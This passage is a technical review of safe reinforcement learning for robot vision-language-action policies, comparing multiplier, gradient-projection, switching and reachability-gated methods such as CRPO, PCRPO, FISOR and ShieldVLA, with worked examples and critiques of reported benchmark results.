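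The lead disappeared on Level II. The per-task percentages are all multiples of two, which suggests 50 attempts per task and 800 per level. At that sample size, the gap between 49.62% and 49.50% is one attempt. SafeVLA also had slightly fewer collisions than *SafeDojo* on this level.

The rerun may understate what SafeVLA can do. Every reinforcement learning method had the same number of policy updates as *SafeDojo*, which used only 20 to 100. The settings in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments imply that they trained SafeVLA for thousands of rounds, which would have given its multiplier much longer to adjust. *SafeDojo* also trained a separate policy for each task, whereas the SafeVLA rerun apparently trained one for each suite.

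Separating the task and safety signals and normalising each on its own did not make safety independent of success. On Level I, the full method had collisions in 17% of successful attempts and 45% of failed ones. SafeVLA's figures were almost the same, at 17% and 43%. Collisions probably caused some of the failures.

The developers also tested the methods on physical Franka arms, using five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster, with a box in the way. Each method made ten attempts per task. *SafeDojo* completed the task in 76% of attempts and did so safely in 70%, compared with 40% and 36% for SafeVLA. WoVR, another method that trains on reward alone in imagined video, completed the task in 66% of attempts but safely in only 22%, so two-thirds of its successes involved hitting the box. The exact rates are uncertain with 50 attempts per method, but the large gap between *SafeDojo* and WoVR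 is some evidence from physical robots that a separate cost signal matters even for a policy that is already good at the task.

### Ablations and the starting multiplier

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see what it contributes. *SafeDojo*'s ablations cover a single Level I task, the bowl task on which fixed and adjustable multipliers gave almost the same safe success. Replacing the constrained update with unconstrained optimisation lowered success from 60% to 40% and safe success from 48% to 34%. *SafeDojo* attributes these drops partly to collisions that disrupt the task.

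None of the ablations compares combining the task and safety signals before normalising with normalising each one first, so they do not show how much separate normalisation contributed. The method takes that step from Girgis and colleagues, whose driving experiment tests it more directly.

The update rule limits how far a run of 20 to 100 updates can correct the starting multiplier. Predicted cost lies between 0 and 1, so with a budget of 0.2 the multiplier can rise by at most 0.04 per update and fall by at most 0.01. Starting from 0.6, it cannot drop below 0.4 in 20 updates, even if the contact predictor outputs zero every time. At a predicted cost of 0.1, falling from 0.6 to 0.2 would take 80 updates. Starting from 0.1 with a predicted cost of 0.3, the multiplier would need 20 updates to reach 0.2, which could be the whole run.

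By the end, the selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, so the multiplier λ was still falling. If training had continued at that cost, λ would eventually have reached zero. The penalty that shaped this policy was therefore largely the one the developers chose at the start. They picked 0.2 because it worked best on this task, much as they would have tuned a fixed penalty.

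### Predicted cost and actual collisions

A robot can stay within the predicted-cost budget and still be unsafe. On the bowl task, the full method had collisions in 28% of its attempts in the simulator, although its predicted cost was well under the limit. *SafeDojo* states that the lower predicted cost does not establish that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment.

Part of the gap comes from how the cost is defined. Even with perfect predictions, a robot that touched an obstacle for three steps in every attempt would have a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the budget of 0.2, but its safe success rate would be zero. The budget would also allow prolonged contact in a fifth of all attempts, as long as the rest had none.

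Prediction errors can add to the gap. On held-out data, the contact predictor ranked a random contact step above a random safe step 97% of the time on one suite and 91% on the suite with the longest tasks. The video model bases new predictions on its own earlier ones, so small errors build up and make reward and cost less reliable late in an attempt. Training also favours movements that the predictors score well by mistake. Separate normalisation can amplify these errors. If all 16 attempts are safe, it still scales small random differences between their predicted costs into full-sized cost advantages.

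Like SafeVLA's cost, the contact labels also ignore how hard the robot hits an obstacle.

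## Conflicting gradients

Even when reward and cost are recorded and normalised separately, both objectives change the same policy parameters, so an update that raises reward may also raise cost. Some methods therefore keep the two policy gradients separate as well, and either alter them when they conflict or apply only one in each update.

### How one gradient overrides the other

Let g_r be the gradient that raises expected reward and g_s the gradient that lowers expected cost, so g_s = −∇J_c. If an update moves the parameters a small distance α in direction v, reward rises by about α(g_r·v) and cost falls by about α(g_s·v). The gradients conflict when g_r·g_s is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90°. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same condition with the opposite sign, because it uses the gradient that increases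 cost.

For example, a policy with two parameters might have a task gradient g_r = (3, 0) and a safety gradient g_s = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3, so they conflict. Their sum is (2, 1), and a step of size α along it raises reward by 6α but also raises cost by α. The step makes the robot less safe even though it includes the safety gradient, because the task gradient is about twice as long.

Projection removes the part of the task gradient that works against safety:

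g_r′ = g_r − (g_r·g_s / |g_s|²) g_s = (3, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).

The result is at right angles to g_s, so following it leaves cost unchanged to first order but halves the gain in reward, from 9α to 4.5α. The table compares the possible updates, with all changes in units of α.

| Update | Direction | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone | (3, 0) | +9 | +3 |
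| Safety gradient alone | (−1, 1) | −3 | −2 |
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | +6 | +1 |
| Projected task gradient alone | (1.5, 1.5) | +4.5 | 0 |
| Projected task gradient plus safety gradient | (0.5, 2.5) | +1.5 | −2 |
| Task gradient plus projected safety gradient | (3, 1) | +9 | +2 |
| Both projected, then added | (1.5, 2.5) | +4.5 | −1 |

The projected task gradient is the original plus 1.5 times the safety gradient, so projection weights the safety gradient much as a Lagrange multiplier would. Unlike a multiplier, though, this weight depends only on the two gradients in the current batch, not on how far cost has been over budget.

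These changes are estimates for small steps. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) projects task updates for language models and shows that curvature and noise can make safety drift even when every update is at right angles to the estimated safety gradient.

### Gradient surgery

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of projection as PCGrad, a way to train one network on several tasks. PCGrad compares each task's gradient with the others in random order, removes the conflicting component wherever the dot product is negative, and adds up the results. With two conflicting objectives, it projects both gradients, as in the last row of the table. The gain on each objective is then sin²φ times what its own gradient would have produced alone, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. In the example, φ is 135°,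 so each gain is halved.

According to Yu and colleagues, conflicting gradients are not harmful by themselves, because their plain sum is still the right direction for improving the sum of the objectives. They become a problem when they also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high. A step can then improve the dominant task less than expected and harm the other more than expected. The plain sum is also a poor fit for safety when a developer has a cost budget, because the aim is to maximise reward within that budget, rather than reward minus cost.

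Their first theorem covers two convex losses with a smooth combined gradient and a small enough step size. Under those assumptions, PCGrad converges either to the best value of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. Neural-network losses are not convex. A second theorem drops convexity and gives conditions under which a single PCGrad update does at least as well on the summed loss as an ordinary one. The curvature and the step size must be large enough, and the conflict must satisfy

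cos φ ≤ −2|g_1||g_2| / (|g_1|² + |g_2|²).

The worked example narrowly fails this condition because its cosine is −0.71 and the condition requires −0.77 or lower. It would pass if the task gradient were twice as long. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and neither theorem involves a cost budget.

The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A single policy trained with PCGrad and soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. A single policy trained without PCGrad learned fewer than half in each set. Separate policies for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. These results concern competing tasks, and none of the tasks had a safety cost.

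*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It also notes that PCGrad relies on the random order of projections to work well, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. The order has no effect when there is only one reward and one cost, but it would matter for a robot with a separate cost for each hazard.

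Later research on language model safety has differed on which gradient to project. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) projects only the task gradient and then adds a weighted safety gradient. With a weight of 1, this gives the (0.5, 2.5) row of the table. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead projects the safety gradient, to protect the model's general abilities. *NeuronGuard* (2026) chooses which gradient to project at random, to avoid favouring either objective. In the worked example, with both gradients weighted equally, random choice would average a reward gain of 5.25 and no reduction in cost. Projection that favours neither objective can therefore fail to improve safety when the task gradient is much longer than the safety gradient.

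### Alternating between reward and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, avoid adding the gradients at all. At each update, their algorithm estimates the policy's expected reward and each expected cost, then follows one rule:

- If every cost is at most its budget plus a tolerance η, take one step to increase reward.
- Otherwise, pick any cost above that level and take one step to reduce it.

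CRPO chooses one objective for the whole policy at each update, whereas ShieldVLA switches between objectives according to the robot's state. CRPO doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier, so no penalty remains once the safety cost is back within its limit.

Near the budget, though, successive steps partly undo each other. If the gradients in the example stayed constant, two reward steps would raise cost by 6α and three cost steps would lower it by the same amount. Together, the five steps would move the parameters by (3, 3), twice the projected task gradient. CRPO's alternating steps therefore have the same effect as projection but take more updates.

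Xu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and sufficiently accurate value estimates, the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, from any starting policy. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many updates. For a two-layer network of width m, under additional assumptions, a further error shrinks only as about m^(−1/8), so halving it would require a network 256 times as wide. In that setting, constraint violation falls as 1/√T, compared with 1/T^(1/4) in an earlier analysis of a multiplier method.

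The theorems apply to a policy chosen at random from those at which CRPO took a reward step, all of which had an estimated cost within the tolerance. If the tolerance is small and the estimates are good, the chosen policy could not be one like A in the earlier example, which had twice the permitted violations.

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two classic control problems, each with two constraints. In one, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost for entering certain zones or letting the pole tilt more than 6 degrees. In the other, a two-link pendulum must swing up without applying torque in certain directions. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each result averaged ten training runs. CRPO brought costs below their limits faster than a multiplier method, then held them almost exactly at the limits. The multiplier method met the limits by the end but tended to enforce them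 too strictly or too loosely, and it earned less reward. The multiplier method's best step size differed tenfold between the two problems, while CRPO's learning curves on the pendulum hardly changed for tolerances between 0.5 and 10.

A robot policy fine-tuned from demonstrations can start far over its safety budget, a case these experiments did not test. SafeVLA's starting model, for example, averaged 13.5 violations on navigation, against a budget of about 2.5. CRPO would make only updates that reduce violations until the policy came within the tolerance. Nothing in those updates would preserve the robot's ability to do the task, so the policy could reach the tolerance by learning to stand still.

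### Switching softly

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine CRPO's switching with projection. Their method, PCRPO, replaces the single threshold with a band around the budget. In one experiment on a simulated walking robot, the budget was 40 and the band extended 20 on either side, which gives three cases:

| Estimated cost | Update |
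|---|---|
| Above 60 | Reduce cost only |
| Between 20 and 60 | Use both gradients |
| Below 20 | Increase reward only |

Inside the band, PCRPO averages the two gradients if they agree. If they conflict, it projects each against the other before averaging. The combined update is half of PCGrad's, so the new element is the band. The limiting cases need care in implementation because the paper's text and algorithm listing give different rules for when one side of the band is infinitely wide. The listing matches the three cases above.

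Gu and colleagues argue for projection because it gives a longer combined gradient than plain averaging. This holds in the worked example, where the lengths are 1.46 and 1.12, but not when one gradient is much longer than the other. If the safety gradient were a tenth as long, projection would give a length of 1.10 and plain averaging 1.45. Length is also a poor basis for comparison, since a long step can raise cost.

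They also prove that performance, defined as reward minus cost, improves at every combined update if the gradient is smooth, the step size is small enough and the angle is below 180°. This doesn't guarantee that each objective improves or that cost meets the budget. The proof also doesn't cover cost-only updates, which can lower performance. In the example, following the safety gradient alone reduces reward by 3 but cost by only 2. Gu and colleagues claim convergence to the optimum, but a policy that improves at every step can still end at a local optimum. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which reuses the method for learning from recorded data, states that the improvement guarantee assumes convexity.

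In the learning curves, PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO at lower cost on two simulated tasks, walking and standing up. In two other tasks, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged robot incurred a cost for every step above a speed limit. PCRPO stayed within the limit on both, but PPO with a multiplier did not, using the same starting multiplier and step size as SafeVLA. The policies in these speed-limit tests had two hidden layers of 64 units. The walker's cost measured motor effort, which provides little evidence about collisions, and training ignored safety for its first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration.

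Gu and colleagues also compared PCRPO with a version of PCGrad that projects only the cost gradient, whereas Yu and colleagues' algorithm projects both gradients. The tested version is the (3, 1) row of the table, which increases cost. The results appear to favour PCRPO, but they show the danger of projecting only the cost gradient and do not establish whether PCRPO outperforms Yu and colleagues' algorithm.

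### Computation, noise and the choice of band

A multiplier method can combine the two advantages first and calculate one gradient. CRPO also needs only one policy gradient per update. Projection needs both gradients, which takes two backward passes through the network. For a model with 7 billion trainable parameters, storing the extra gradient at two bytes per number would take 14 GB. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reduces a similar overhead by recalculating its reference gradients only every few steps.

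The measured angle between reward and cost gradients can also be misleading. Both gradients come from the same actions, and for a single action both are multiples of the same vector, ∇ log π. If that action is better than average for reward and worse for cost, such as reaching straight across the table, the gradients are exactly opposed and projecting both leaves no update. Yu and colleagues expect sampling noise to make exact opposition unlikely, but in their setting each task has its own data. Larger batches reduce the problem without removing it. Gu and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which methods of this kind fail to reach an optimum because the gradient weights are correlated with the gradient noise.

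Progress can be slow well before the gradients are exactly opposed. At an angle of 170°, PCGrad keeps only 3% of each objective's possible gain. Yu and colleagues did not see such stalling in their experiments, but *KFCPO* (2025) warns that projection alone can weaken the constraint or destabilise training when the gradients are nearly opposed. It also weights the gradients by how close the policy is to its cost limit, giving reward more influence when the policy is well within that limit.

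Finally, the developer must choose a tolerance or a band in the units of the cost. The budgets in Gu and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.08 to 1,200, so no single width would suit them all. A tolerance of 0.5 would be more than a third of SafeVLA's pick-up budget. Rare accidents make the choice harder. If 31 attempts have no violations and one has 100, the average is 3.1, and CRPO with a budget of 2 and a tolerance of 0.5 would use the next update only to reduce cost. A wider band makes such switches less frequent, but updates inside it keep reducing cost, so the policy may settle well below its budget and give up reward. Gu and colleagues found that cost settled at the edge of a fixed band but reached the limit when they gradually narrowed the band.

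### Evidence from pretrained robot policies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to project a task gradient against a safety gradient while fine-tuning a VLA. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues give three examples of building safety into policy training but describe none as using projection. Tayal and Nambi write that current approaches rely mainly on Lagrangian optimisation. The evidence on conflict between reward and safety cost therefore comes from small policies trained from scratch. CRPO is still used as a baseline in such work, including *CRAX* (2026), a safe reinforcement learning benchmark, and *MDPO* (2026), which studies simulated robot hands.

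Researchers have applied projection to large robot policies for other purposes. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tunes a policy with an extra loss that directs its attention to relevant parts of the image. Conflicts between the gradient of this loss and the action gradient triggered projection 11,152 times in 20,000 steps, and training was unstable without projection. In *ATI-VLA* (2026), the competing objectives were predicting future observations and choosing actions. PCGrad raised the average cosine between their gradients from −0.29 to −0.09 and improved performance, but training the objectives in separate stages worked better.

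*Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) is closer to the safety problem because it uses reinforcement learning. It takes a single policy, already trained to imitate specialist policies, and fine-tunes it on two behaviours. When the behaviours shared a critic, training tended to neglect walking, which had smaller rewards, even with PCGrad. Combining PCGrad with a separate critic for each behaviour gave higher and more balanced returns, which suggests that projecting gradients doesn't remove the need for separate value estimates.

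Gradients may also conflict less often in some robot tasks than these methods assume. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) trains VLAs on manipulation tasks where better-quality movement tends to help complete the task, and adds the rewards for movement quality and task completion. Avoiding collisions that make the robot drop the cup would help in the same way, and SafeVLA's navigation policy improved on both task success and safety cost early in training. Measuring the angle between the safety and task gradients during a run like SafeVLA's would show how often they conflict.

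## Switching objectives in unsafe states

Feasibility-based methods choose the training objective according to the robot's state, because a robot crossing an empty corridor needs different corrections from one about to hit a vase. They optimize for the task if the robot can still avoid every future safety violation and would still be able to after its next move. Otherwise, they optimize only for safety.

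### The worst margin ahead

These methods start from a safety margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from a violation. The margin is negative during a violation and zero or positive otherwise. For a gripper near a vase, it could be the clearance in centimetres. A margin of −2 would then mean that the gripper has pushed 2 cm into the space where the vase stood.

A cost critic adds up violations over an attempt. The reachability value instead gives the worst margin still to come if the robot acts as safely as possible:

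V(s) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t), starting from s_0 = s.

A state is feasible if V(s) is zero or positive, which means some course of action avoids every future violation. If V(s) is negative, every course of action leads to a violation, and the state is infeasible. A robot can be in an infeasible state even while its current margin is large, for example when it is moving too fast to stop before the vase. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory.

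Training finds V by working backwards from later states to earlier ones, a calculation called a backup:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Suppose the gripper starts 10 cm from the vase and can take a straight route or a detour, each lasting two more steps:

| | Straight: clearance | Straight: value | Detour: clearance | Detour: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
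| Step 3 | −2 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| Step 2 | 4 | min(4, −2) = −2 | 3 | min(3, 5) = 3 |

The two routes meet at step 1, where V = min{10, max(−2, 3)} = 3. The starting state is feasible because the detour exists. If the gripper were moving too fast to turn, only the straight route would remain, and the value at the start would be −2 despite the 10 cm of clearance.

Repeating this exact backup with a learned critic need not settle on a single answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with the usual remedy, a discount factor γ that acts as the probability of the attempt continuing:

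V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(s′) }.

As γ approaches 1, this converges to the original value. At γ = 0.9, the straight route has a value of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.4 at step 2 and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1.4) = −0.26 at the start. One step before the start, with the same 10 cm of clearance, the value would be +0.77, so a robot certain to hit the vase would count as safe. The discount factor therefore limits how early the critic can detect a collision course.

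### FISOR and learning from recorded attempts

A multiplier fails in an infeasible state because no penalty is large enough to remove a violation that the robot can't avoid. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state its own multiplier and proves that the multiplier grows without limit in infeasible states. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the reachability value as the constraint. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) build on that work in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. Their method, FISOR, learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, both safe and unsafe.

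FISOR has three stages:

1. It learns the reachability value from the recordings. The minimum or maximum over all possible actions would include actions that nobody recorded, so FISOR uses a lopsided regression that leans towards the safest recorded ones.
2. It learns which recorded actions earned more task reward than usual, without reference to the policy it will train.
3. It trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, with a weight on each. In a feasible state, the weight increases with the action's reward advantage but is zero if the action leads out of the feasible region. In an infeasible state, the weight depends only on how far the action reduces the worst violation to come.

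FISOR uses no multiplier, and mistakes in the policy cannot affect the safety estimate. The policy is a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct good actions, such as passing a vase on the left or on the right. When deployed, FISOR samples 16 actions from the policy and carries out the one with the best safety estimate.

Zheng and colleagues tested seven methods on 26 simulated driving and movement tasks, with three training runs each. FISOR was the only method that stayed under the cost limit on every task, but on three tasks it achieved almost nothing, with a reward between −0.04 and 0.01 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best behaviour in the data. On one of these, a swimming task, another method scored 0.67, though at 1.47 times the cost limit. Training in separate stages therefore does not prevent safety from dominating the finished policy.

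Both parts of the method mattered. Without the safety objective, the policy had no training signal in infeasible states, and cost exceeded the limit on five of the six car tasks tested, rising on one from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit. When an ordinary cost critic replaced the reachability value for identifying the feasible region, reward fell on all eight tasks tested, in one case from 0.73 to −0.33. Summed cost can't be negative, so a perfectly safe state sits exactly on the boundary of the feasible region, and small errors can make it look infeasible. The reachability value extends well to either side of zero, so small errors are less likely to change how a state is classified.

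The more recent offline method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) keeps the same split between feasible and infeasible states. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) applies this split to a policy that learns from its own new attempts.

### ShieldVLA's estimate of the margin

Tayal and Nambi apply the idea to VLAs. A simulator can report the distance to every obstacle, but a robot that relies on cameras has no such number. ShieldVLA therefore estimates the margin from images:

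1. The robot makes a set of attempts, and each attempt gets a single label for whether anything unsafe happened in it.
2. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters scores every frame. On the simpler driving tasks it answers five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room is left. The answers, weighted by 5, 4, 5, 2 and 3, add up to a severity score ρ between 0 and 19.
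3. Logistic regression converts ρ into the probability that the frame comes from an unsafe attempt, P = σ(aρ + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
4. The estimated margin is −(aρ + b).

For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −4, a frame with ρ = 6 has a 27% probability of coming from an unsafe attempt and a margin of 1, while a frame with ρ = 10 has a 73% probability and a margin of −1. A margin of zero means that this probability is 50%, not that the robot is touching something. The labels are crude because every frame of an unsafe attempt counts as unsafe, including the harmless ones at the beginning.

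The resulting scores are weak on individual frames. In household navigation, a random frame from an unsafe attempt scored as more severe than one from a safe attempt about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be partly because the prompt for that task includes a statement that the simulator has detected a violation, whichever frame the model is given. On a wheeled-robot task, the comparable figure for difficult frames just before contact was 51%. It rose to 61% after a larger model examined pairs of frames that the scores had ranked wrongly and proposed two more questions.

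Better scores did not clearly produce a better policy. A 2-billion-parameter scorer often gave the same answer to every question about a frame. With its scores, ShieldVLA still completed 56% of the wheeled-robot attempts safely, at an average cost of 7.59. With the larger scorer, it completed 54% safely, at an average cost of 6.90.

### The gated update

The safety critic, Q^s(o, a), estimates the reachability value when the robot sees o and takes action a. It is a separate network that learns alongside the policy from a store of past attempts. For each observation, training takes the policy's average action ā and compares the critic's estimate with a small threshold δ:

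ζ = 1 if Q^s(o, ā) > δ, and 0 otherwise.

This 0-or-1 switch is the gate. The policy then minimises

L = E[ ζ · L_reward + β(1 − ζ) · L_safety ], where L_safety = −Q^s(o, ā).

L_reward is the ordinary PPO loss for the task. When ζ = 1, the safety gradient is zero, and the robot trains as it would on reward alone. When ζ = 0, the reward gradient is zero, and the update shifts the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

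The gate tests the action the robot is about to take, so it can switch to the safety objective even in a feasible state. In the vase example, a policy that prefers the straight route has ζ = 0 at the start, although a detour exists. Training shifts the average action towards the detour until the estimate rises above δ, and then the gate switches back to the task reward.

Gating confines the balancing problem to the states that the critic flags, but does not remove it, because the coefficient β still has to be balanced. ShieldVLA adjusts β to meet a cost budget, much as SafeVLA adjusts its multiplier, but keeps it between 0.5 and 15. Suppose 60 of the 64 steps in a round pass the gate and the other four train for safety. Depending on β, each of those four counts for between half and 15 times as much as a task step, before any difference in gradient size. Both kinds of step change the same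 network, so a strong correction beside a vase can also alter how the robot drives down a corridor.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to feasibility-based training in general. They tested two such methods on a simple problem in which an object must stay within a set distance of the centre but earns more reward beyond that distance. The method from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gave very different results across three training runs, and a version of CRPO that used reachability values let the object cross the boundary. The researchers suggest unstable multipliers and competing updates as the causes but did not isolate either. They did not test ShieldVLA's gate.

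The gate's formula also leaves a gap, because it checks only the average action, while PPO reinforces the actions the robot tried, which vary randomly around that average. Suppose the average action passes safely beside the vase, but one variation clips it and reaches the cup sooner. The gate stays at 1, so the reward update makes the clipping action more likely with no penalty. Training switches to safety only when the average itself has drifted too close. FISOR closes this gap by giving zero weight to each recorded action that leads out of the feasible region.

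### Results against SafeVLA

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, using the same starting model, the same amount of training and 200 test attempts for each. In Dubins-VL, a car moving at constant speed steers around obstacles seen from above. Its policy is a small network, not a full VLA. In TurtleBot-Nav, a wheeled robot drives past a cylinder to a coloured ball. In Franka-Reach, a robot arm reaches past an upright cylinder for a target. The other two environments are tasks from Safety-CHORES. The table gives safe success rate and average cumulative cost.

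| Environment | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.32 / 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.54 / 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.68 / 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.49 / 5.50 | 39% |
| Franka-Reach | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.45 / 3.50 | 74% |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in every case, and its safe success rate was 0.13 higher on average. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the figures in its results table give an average of 47%, or 55% if the costs are summed before the reduction is calculated. The difference seems to come from Dubins-VL, where the table lists ShieldVLA's cost as 1.3 but the text describes it as zero, which would give 57%.

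VisionCBF, which adds a run-time filter to a fixed policy, had a lower cost in all five environments than SafeVLA, which Tayal and Nambi call the strongest published baseline. ShieldVLA's cost was only about 17% lower than VisionCBF's on average, and it was higher on household navigation, at 1.44 against 1.22. ShieldVLA was clearly better at completing tasks. On household navigation, it succeeded safely in 68% of attempts, compared with 24% for VisionCBF.

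The comparison has no clear reward-only baseline. The paper describes its "unconstrained" policies as fine-tuned without a safety mechanism, but they may be the starting models. On fetch, the unconstrained policy's cost was 14.1, close to the 13.97 of Zhang and colleagues' demonstration-trained starting model and far below the 43.4 of their reward-only policy. On TurtleBot-Nav, the unconstrained success rate of 0.30 matches the appendix's figure for a policy trained only on demonstrations. If these are the starting models, the results do not show how much the gate reduces task success compared with training for reward alone.

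ShieldVLA's final cost was under its budget in three environments. It exceeded the budget on TurtleBot-Nav (6.90 against a budget of 3.0) and Franka-Reach (3.50 against 2.0). On TurtleBot-Nav, test attempts could last 400 steps but training attempts only 100, which may explain the excess. Franka-Reach used a 400-step limit for both, so this explanation does not apply there.

The team also changed colours and lighting during testing. ShieldVLA's cost stayed below SafeVLA's in every condition. On household navigation, when both were changed, ShieldVLA's cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77, while SafeVLA's rose from 1.82 to 3.27. Tayal and Nambi suggest that unfamiliar images make the critic more conservative, so the gate switches to safety earlier. But this would require the critic to run during the test, and they describe the finished policy as running without it. Slower or shorter movement in unfamiliar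 scenes could also lower the cost, though safe success on navigation did not drop.

### Gating or a better critic

ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA in its safety signal, critic and gate. Tayal and Nambi tested the gate's effect separately by training a version on TurtleBot-Nav that kept the critic and image scores but replaced the gate with an adjustable penalty in the policy update.

| Training | Safe success | Cost |
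|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| New critic with a penalty | 0.33 | 7.80 |
| New critic with the gate | 0.54 | 6.90 |

The new critic and its training signal reduced cost by 6.8 before any gating, which is 88% of the total reduction of 7.7. The gate accounts for the whole gain in success, so its main benefit on this task was that it let the robot complete more attempts without violations.

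The experiment mainly tests how to train in unsafe states. The penalty, λ · max(0, −Q^s), is zero wherever the critic's estimate is positive, so both versions train for reward alone in states that look clearly safe. In unsafe states, the penalty version adds a safety term to the task reward, while the gated version drops the reward. The result suggests that dropping the reward there helps. It does not show whether it helps to remove safety costs from safe states, and that removal is the biggest difference between ShieldVLA and SafeVLA. The comparison also covers only one environment.

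### When the gate closes too early

A second experiment replaced the image-based margin with a binary collision label, +1 for a safe step and −5 for a collision. The critic's design and the gating stayed the same.

| Environment | Binary label | Image-based margin |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.31 / 2.80 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Franka-Reach | 0.25 / 1.20 | 0.45 / 3.50 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.65 / 1.60 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
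| Safety-CHORES fetch | 0.60 / 7.14 | 0.49 / 5.50 |

On TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, the binary label cut safety cost by about 60% but also cut safe successes by more than 40%. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to the gate switching to the safety objective too early, which keeps the policy out of areas that are actually safe. Too few training steps are then left for the task, so safety dominates even though the two objectives never share a step.

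The discounted backup can cause this. With labels of +1 and −5, the value k steps before a collision is 1 − 6γ^k. TurtleBot-Nav uses γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, so an accurate critic would keep the gate on safety for the 36 steps before the collision, more than a third of a 100-step training attempt. With Franka-Reach's settings of 0.99 and 0.08, it would do so for 186 steps. Much of the delay comes from the unequal labels, since with +1 and −1 the TurtleBot figure would be 15 steps. The experiment therefore does not show that every binary label would fail this badly.

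This calculation applies when the robot is going to collide, even if it could still avoid the collision. On TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, the critic's training target uses the next action from the robot's current policy. A policy that usually ends in a collision therefore makes many earlier states look infeasible, even though a better policy could avoid the collision. On the two household tasks, which have only 20 possible actions, the target uses the best next action instead. That could be why the binary label did little harm to navigation.

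On fetch, the binary label raised safe success by 11 points and cumulative cost by 30%. Both can rise together if the attempts that go wrong involve more violations. Task performance improved on fetch, and its 3-point drop on navigation could easily be chance, although the paper describes it as collapsing on three of the four environments. An image-based margin clearly helped on two out of four tasks.

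### Errors in the critic

A gate can turn a small error in the critic into a complete change of objective. If the critic wrongly classifies a state as safe, training there optimises reward with no safety penalty. Raising β does not help, because β affects only the steps that the critic flags as unsafe. A conventional multiplier is cruder but avoids this problem, because it penalises recorded costs wherever they occur. If the critic wrongly classifies a state as unsafe, the robot gets no task signal there.

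Li, Kim and Herbert show how a threshold can guard against the first kind of error. In ShieldVLA's terms, if the critic's error never exceeds ε, setting δ to at least ε keeps every infeasible state or action out of reward training. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε. *Safe Score Matching* says such a bound is hard to establish for a critic that learns from changing data, and its experiments use a threshold of zero.

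In practice, developers choose δ by trial. Tayal and Nambi varied it on Dubins-VL with the same trained critic:

| δ | Safe success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 4.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost by four-fifths without reducing success. At 0.20, the setting used for the main results, safe success fell to 0.37. The thresholds have no physical unit because the image-based margin depends on how the logistic regression fits a particular set of frames. A value that works for one robot may be too strict or too lax for another.

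On Dubins-VL, training with a perfect margin, based on exact distances from the simulator, gave the method a safe success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13, only slightly better than the 0.32 and 1.30 it reached from images. Most of the remaining failures on this task must therefore come from something other than the image scores, such as the critic's learning, the gate or the small policy network.

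The printed formula for the critic's training target may also introduce an error. It multiplies the margin at the last step of an attempt by 1 − γ, although the text says this step should keep its full margin. With γ = 0.99, a comfortable final margin of 5 would become 0.05, which does not exceed the threshold on the household tasks. If the code follows the formula, training could switch to the safety objective at the end of a safe attempt.

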